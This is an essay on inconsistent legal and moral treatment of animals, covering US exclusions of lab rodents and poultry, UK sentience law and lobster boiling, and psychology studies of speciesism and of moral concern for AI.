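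The Department of Agriculture began excluding purpose-bred rats, mice and birds from its regulations in the early 1970s. A notice in the Federal Register (1999) records a petition to include them. Paulus-Jagric (2005), in *Laboratory Animals*, traces a dispute of nearly forty years involving all three branches of government. In 2000 the department settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start writing rules for the excluded animals. A research lobby challenged the settlement and lost in September 2001, according to a timeline in *Who Says Rats and Mice Are Not “Animals”?* (Leary, 2017). Congress then wrote the exclusion into the Animal Welfare Act in May 2002. Senator Jesse Helms, who proposed the amendment, argued that regulation would burden researchers with paperwork and expense.

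Doubts about sentience cannot justify the exclusion, because rats are mammals and almost all scientists accept that mammals are sentient. Differences in capacities don't justify it either, because the Act covers hamsters and nobody has shown that a hamster has more to lose than a rat. Even within a species, the exclusion applies to a purpose-bred mouse but not to a wild mouse that researchers trap for an experiment, even if both undergo the same procedure. If relationships matter here, the purpose-bred mouse has the stronger claim to protection, because people who create an animal and make it dependent on them normally take on extra duties to it.

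Helms argued that covering rats and mice would be impractical, which is the most serious defence of excluding them. They make up most of the mammals in laboratories, so inspecting their housing and checking their records would cost a lot. But a shortage of inspectors is a reason to inspect less often or shorten the forms, and it doesn't explain why scientists should have no duty under the Act to give a rat an anaesthetic. Laboratories with money from the US Public Health Service already have to follow a policy that covers all vertebrates, so the duty is evidently workable for rats. That policy also narrows the gap left by the Act's definition, although a privately funded laboratory can escape both sets of rules.

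### Chickens in American slaughterhouses

The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act requires American slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs, sheep and other livestock insensible to pain before killing them, except in religious slaughter. The US Department of Agriculture does not count chickens and turkeys as livestock. Its Food Safety and Inspection Service acknowledged in *Treatment of Live Poultry Before Slaughter* (2005) that no specific federal statute requires the humane handling and slaughter of poultry.

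The historical reason is mainly the wording Congress chose in 1958, which names several mammals and adds "other livestock". In 2008 a federal judge ruled that Congress had not meant this phrase to include birds. An appeal court later set the ruling aside because the plaintiffs lacked standing. In a petition to the agency, the campaign group Mercy for Animals (2020) called the agency's refusal to protect poultry under the law "a major gap".

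Birds come under the Poultry Products Inspection Act instead, which is mostly about food. In its 2005 notice, FSIS reminded slaughterhouses to treat birds humanely, in line with "good commercial practices", because mistreated birds are more likely to become adulterated meat. Jones and Strong (2023), in *The Welfare of Birds at Slaughter in the United States*, describe the notice as a response to undercover investigations of cruelty in some of the country's largest plants. The notice's reasoning gives a bird's pain only indirect importance, and it doesn't apply when a worker hurts a bird but leaves the meat sound. Woodruff (2024) therefore argues that the inspection law is no substitute for including poultry in the slaughter law.

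The department has said it lacks the authority to do more. The Animal Welfare Institute (2022), which campaigns for stricter rules, replied that inspectors already check for good commercial practices on every shift in every poultry plant and often intervene when they find violations. State cruelty laws do apply to chickens, but a lawyer for Mercy for Animals told *Modern Farmer* that most of these laws exempt standard industry practices (*Poultry Aren’t Listed Under the Humane Slaughter Rule. Why?*, 2017). Such an exemption lets the industry help decide what counts as cruelty, since a painful method becomes lawful once enough companies use it.

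A hierarchy of status might justify spending less to prevent a chicken's pain than a pig's, but it wouldn't justify leaving the chicken's pain out of the law. Americans kill more than nine billion chickens a year, so even if harm to a chicken counted for much less than harm to a pig, the total would be large. Killing so many animals makes stunning harder to supervise, but British slaughterhouse rules cover chickens, which suggests that this difficulty can be overcome.

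### Which animals count in British law

The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than humans, any cephalopod mollusc and any decapod crustacean. The Act set up the Animal Sentience Committee, a group of experts who can report on how ministers' decisions take animal welfare into account, but it did not make it an offence to hurt a crab. The minister responsible must respond to a committee report within three months (Defra, 2026).

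The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes cruelty to animals an offence in England and Wales, covers only vertebrates. The *Animal Welfare Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* justify this limit on the ground that vertebrates were "currently the only demonstrably sentient animals". This is an unusually good reason because evidence can overturn it. The government can extend the Act to invertebrates if it is satisfied, on scientific evidence, that they can feel pain or suffer. Birch and colleagues named this Act in their 2021 recommendation, but it still doesn't cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives.

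The boundaries differ again in other statutes. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (January 2026) compares them, and the table below draws on that comparison.

| Law | Pig | Trout | Octopus | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
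| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | Yes | No | No | No |

A scientist therefore needs a licence for a painful experiment on an octopus but not for one on a crab. Someone without veterinary training may put a tracking device into a trout, but the same procedure on a pig would count as veterinary surgery. The committee called these differences "unjustifiable on scientific grounds" and recommended using the 2022 definition throughout. It accepted that economic interests would affect how fully Parliament followed this recommendation.

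Some of the exclusions have a practical purpose. Fish farms may need to anaesthetise fish every week to check for disease, and the committee suggested letting trained people other than vets continue doing some of this work. The need for frequent checks is a reason to change who may carry out a procedure, but not to care less about whether it hurts.

Officials have also cited practicality to explain why they are regulating the use of crabs in laboratories more slowly. According to the Home Office's *Regulation of decapods used in science* (2026), ministers chose a "phased approach" that begins with industry-led welfare standards. This may be sensible for a year or two, while regulators work out how to care for shrimp well. Practicality is a weaker reason for treating crabs and octopuses differently permanently, especially since regulators already license experiments on octopuses.

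Including crabs in the 2006 Act might change less than campaigners hope. The Act does not apply to anything that happens in the normal course of fishing, so it would not regulate how boats catch crabs. *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* (2024), from A-LAW, a British association of animal lawyers, raises the question of whether inclusion would make any practical difference to invertebrates that people eat. Inclusion could still matter on land, where anyone keeping a live crab would have the same duties of care as someone keeping a fish.

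The committee's solution would leave another division, between the animals on the 2022 list and all others. The list includes nautiluses but not bumblebees, even though bumblebees trade off heat against sugar. On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals wrote to ministers asking for consistent protection and a clear procedure for adding animals to the list. Veit, who signed the letter, points out in *Breaking News* (2026) that ministers can add insects, but no standing process determines when they should consider it.

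### Wild animals and human control

The 2006 Act also excludes free-living wild animals. It covers a fox in a trap or in someone's hands, but not a fox crossing a field. UK Human Rights Blog's *Putting Animals Back into the Animal Welfare Act* (2026) quotes critics who call ownership, domestication and control an artificial test and want protection to depend on suffering instead.

Keeping an animal creates duties to look after it, and the 2006 Act requires keepers to meet their animals' needs. The Act also prohibits causing an animal unnecessary suffering. Keepers' control over their animals is a good reason to limit the duty of care to captive animals, but a poor reason to limit the ban on cruelty, because people can refrain from tormenting a fox they don't keep.

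Other laws fill part of the gap. The Wild Mammals (Protection) Act 1996 makes it an offence to beat, burn, crush or drown a wild mammal with intent to inflict unnecessary suffering. The Act does not protect toads, although if toads are sentient, they do not feel any less because they are not mammals.

### Boiling lobsters alive

Crabs and lobsters already have some protection when people kill them. England's 2015 regulations on welfare at the time of killing include a schedule that applies to invertebrates. It prohibits causing avoidable pain, distress or suffering, and requires the person killing the animal to have the knowledge and skill to do it humanely. Wales has similar regulations from 2014.

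The Animal Law Foundation, a British charity, argued that these rules already make live boiling unlawful. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarises its letter to the Welsh Government, which gives the argument in roughly this form:

1. The regulations prohibit causing a lobster avoidable suffering when killing it.
2. Boiling a conscious lobster makes it suffer.
3. Other methods would cause much less suffering.

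Therefore, live boiling breaks the regulations.

Evidence for the third premise comes from killing times. A trained person can split a lobster lengthwise in no more than ten seconds, whereas Hedges, in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong*, cites evidence that a boiled lobster can take more than two minutes to die. Suppose the pain is equally intense for the whole of both periods. The comparison is then:

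(p × m × i × 120 seconds) ÷ (p × m × i × 10 seconds) = 12

Here p is the probability that lobsters are sentient, m is the weight given to a lobster's pain, and i is its intensity. Both methods kill the same kind of animal, so p and m cancel. On these figures, someone who thinks lobsters are probably not sentient, or that their pain hardly counts, should still regard boiling as twelve times worse than splitting. Her doubts matter only when she weighs the difference against the burden splitting places on the cook.

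Restaurateurs have objected to the costs. *Reino Unido prohíbe hervir langostas y pulpos vivos*, an article in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO, quotes a London restaurant owner who calls electrocuting lobsters absurd. It also reports that the head of the Shellfish Association of Great Britain warned that restaurants might switch to frozen imports, because a stunning machine costs about £3,500. For a restaurant that cooks ten lobsters a week, the machine would cost about £1.35 per lobster over five years. A small pub that sells lobster twice a summer has a stronger objection, but it could learn to split them with a knife or stop selling them live.

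The same article wrongly says that the UK has banned live boiling by law. In December 2025 the government promised guidance for England on lawful killing methods, including a statement that live boiling is not acceptable. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* describes this as existing policy, with no change in the law. Local authorities and other inspectors enforce the regulations, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). The Shellfish Association of Great Britain's *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026) lists New Zealand, Switzerland, Austria and Norway as the countries with nationwide controls on the treatment of crustaceans.

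In July 2026 the Welsh Government also interpreted the law to mean that boiling animals alive is not an acceptable method of slaughter. Neve reports in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* that ministers had asked an expert committee to examine the welfare of decapods throughout the supply chain. Hedges, a member of the Welsh parliament, complained in August that restaurants were still boiling lobsters alive while officials developed the guidance.

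Public opinion about how to treat an animal seems to depend on whether it feels pain. Restaurant Online cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of the British public found it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive *if* they experience pain. People who agreed might still doubt that lobsters feel anything, but their answers suggest that few of them would excuse the practice just because the animal in pain is a lobster.

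### Why people favour some animals

Psychologists have tried to find out whether people's preferences among animals depend on beliefs about minds. Lucius Caviola and two colleagues began in 2019 with a scale of speciesism, which measured how far people agreed with statements that put human interests above those of animals. Over five studies, scores were stable across four weeks and helped predict donations to animal charities and food choices. A high score shows that someone ranks humans above animals, but it doesn't show what that person thinks animals can feel.

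"Humans First" (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants. Most participants gave humans priority over animals even when the animals in the same dilemma were described as having equal or greater mental capacities. When other things were equal, participants gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, but they treated mental capacity as more important for animals than for humans.

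These results count against Kagan's claim that most people are not speciesists. If people cared about persons, as he thinks, they should treat an animal with a human's mental capacities as favorably as the human. He could reply that few participants imagined such an animal, or that a choice about whom to save is weak evidence of how much pain counts. Many participants also thought that every species should put its own members first. This is close to Williams's view of species loyalty, and it makes it seem less likely that their preference for humans rests on a mistake about animals' abilities.

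People who value dogs above pigs can't justify the preference by loyalty to humanity. Caviola and Valerio Capraro reported five studies in 2020 with 3,288 participants in total. They asked some participants to rely on emotion when making choices and others to rely on deliberation. Emotional thinking strengthened the preference for dogs over other animals but weakened the preference for humans over animals. When participants deliberated, they gave dogs, pigs, elephants and chimpanzees roughly equal moral status. Much of the preference for dogs therefore seems to come from liking them, and many people don't endorse it as a judgement about how much the animals matter.

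Another possible explanation is that people lower their opinion of an animal's mind because they eat it. Brock Bastian and three colleagues investigated this in three studies in 2012. In the first, participants attributed fewer mental capacities to animals they considered more suitable for eating. The causation could run either way, since people may choose to eat animals that they consider simple-minded.

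The second study separated the two explanations better. Bastian and colleagues showed meat-eaters a cow or a sheep and told them either that it would spend its time grazing or that it was going to an abattoir. Participants attributed less mind to the animal bound for slaughter. Its destination could not have changed its brain, so the difference must have come from the people rating it. In the third study, participants who expected to eat meat within minutes attributed less mind to the animal than those who expected to eat fruit. The more they reduced their ratings, the less bad they felt. This fits the idea that people deny minds to animals partly to relieve discomfort about eating them.

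Children seem to draw the line between humans and animals less sharply than adults do. In 2021 Matti Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues reported two preregistered studies of 622 adults and children aged five to nine. Participants chose whether to save humans or animals in dilemmas that varied the number of each. Many of the children valued one dog's life as much as one person's. The children valued pigs less than dogs, but most still chose to save ten pigs over one person. Almost all the adults chose to save one person over even a hundred dogs or pigs.

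Wilks and colleagues infer that the strong preference for humans develops late and is probably learned from others. That seems likely, though five-year-olds may also understand less clearly what a human death involves. The children already valued dogs more than pigs, so people may learn to distinguish pets from food before they learn the full adult preference for humans.

### Attitudes towards artificial minds

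Similar methods can test whether people care about substrate. *Substratism* cites earlier findings that people give little moral concern even to AI systems described as indistinguishable from humans. In its own five studies, researchers built and tested a scale to measure this attitude. In the first, they cut a large pool of statements down to eight that seemed to measure a single attitude. They then tested the scale on two new samples and found that scores were related to how threatened people felt by AI and how they interacted with it. In the last two studies, scores predicted whether people put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and donations, and whether they chose to read about a charity for AI rights.

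A man who gives to a dog shelter and not to an AI charity may doubt that any AI feels pain, so his choice alone doesn't show whether he thinks being made of silicon matters morally. A better test would be to persuade him that a particular AI suffers just as a dog does and then ask him to choose again, but few people are likely to believe that about an AI. A participant who reads that an AI is "indistinguishable" from a human may still assume that it feels nothing.

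Some evidence suggests that people don't judge a being's capacity for emotion only by what it is made of. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) found that people attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones, though presumably few of them expected future AIs to be biological.

People can also hesitate to hurt something that they doubt can suffer. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with the language model GPT-4o. In each round, a player could either harm the AI for a small bonus, after which it vividly imitated suffering, or refrain and receive thanks. Players were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, but on average they harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds. They may have held back because they saw a small chance of real suffering, or just because they disliked reading the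 cries. GPT-4o's responses are not evidence that it felt anything, because the researchers had arranged them.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

A psychological explanation of a belief can show at most that the believer's confidence is poor evidence for it, so these experiments don't establish that speciesism is irrational. If hunger makes a man think that cows have simple minds, he may still be right, and finding out would require studying cows.

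Bastian's results somewhat weaken the defence of eating meat that says pigs feel little. Someone who relies on this defence should worry if she tends to think less of pigs' minds when she is about to eat meat. The results are much less of a problem for Williams or Cohen, who can grant that pigs have rich mental lives and still put humans first. Challenging their views requires moral objections, such as those about race or McMahan's superchimp.

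The developmental evidence has the same limit. If adults learned to rank humans far above dogs, they may have learned a prejudice or something true, just as children learn that it is wrong to break a promise even when nobody finds out. The evidence could also be used to cast doubt on either side. A vegetarian may have first become concerned about animals because of her affection for dogs, but her arguments could still be good.

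Psychology matters more when someone's only argument is an intuition. If it seems obvious to someone that a dog's pain matters more than a pig's, but the feeling fades when he thinks it over, he has lost most of his reason for trusting it.

### Raising protection or lowering it

People who accept that two animals are alike in every relevant way can become consistent by treating the less protected one better or the more protected one worse. The Animal Sentience Committee recommends the first when it proposes to include crabs in laws that already cover fish. The food writer Tom Parker Bowles chose the second. In *Shell we?*, he explains that he gave up octopus after seeing a documentary about one, but then reflected that pigs are just as sentient and intelligent, and that he eats them with a clear conscience. "No one likes a hypocrite", he writes, so he has gone back to eating octopus.

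He has made himself consistent, and nothing in the principle that like cases deserve like treatment tells against him. The principle supports either of these arguments:

1. It is wrong to cause an octopus this much suffering for a meal.
2. A pig that suffers as much does not differ from the octopus in any relevant way.

Therefore, it is wrong to cause a pig this much suffering for a meal.

1. It is permissible to cause a pig this much suffering for a meal.
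2. An octopus that suffers as much does not differ from the pig in any relevant way.

Therefore, it is permissible to cause an octopus this much suffering for a meal.

Both arguments are valid, and their second premises make the same comparison. Someone who accepts that comparison has to decide which first premise is better supported, and she can't do that by checking for consistency alone. She needs a view on how strong a reason, if any, there is not to cause suffering.

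That view usually favours raising protection in the cases above. An animal's pain is bad for it whatever its legal status, and people often gain little by ignoring it. Those who believe a pig's suffering is acceptable are also mostly people who eat pigs, and Bastian's experiments give some reason to distrust their judgement. A defender of the second argument could answer that affection distorts judgements about octopuses too, at least among people who have just watched the film. This is fair, but the animal is in pain whether or not people feel affection for it.

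Lowering protection can also be pointless. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this objection to some forms of equality, which would be achieved if sighted people lost their sight, even though this would help no blind person. Similarly, withdrawing anaesthetics from laboratory hamsters would end their advantage over rats without relieving any rat's pain. It might save money, but a supporter would then have to show that the money was worth the hamsters' pain.

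Giving some animals less protection is sometimes right, depending on the evidence about suffering and how else the money could be used. If research showed that nautiluses almost certainly feel nothing, it would make sense to stop spending money on their welfare while keeping the rules for octopuses. A department with a fixed budget might also move some of its inspectors from kennels to poultry plants, which would leave dogs slightly worse off and hens much better off.

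When governments raise protection for animals, they can base it on the wrong trait. On 26 October 2026 the UK government proposed to phase out stunning pigs with high concentrations of carbon dioxide, which can cause panic and breathing difficulties before the pig loses consciousness. Defra's *New plans to end carbon dioxide stunning of pigs to prevent suffering* (2026) justifies the plan partly by calling pigs "highly sentient and intelligent". Intelligence seems less important here than sentience, since a less intelligent pig would find it just as unpleasant to be unable to breathe. The chair of the government's advisory committee gave the better reason that more humane, legal alternatives exist.

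A month later, a trade agreement with the European Union put the plan in doubt. Nation.Cymru's *RSPCA* reports that the animal charity fears closer alignment with EU rules will prevent Britain from adopting higher standards for farm animals. The agreement would make the treatment of British and European pigs more similar, but it could leave British pigs worse off.
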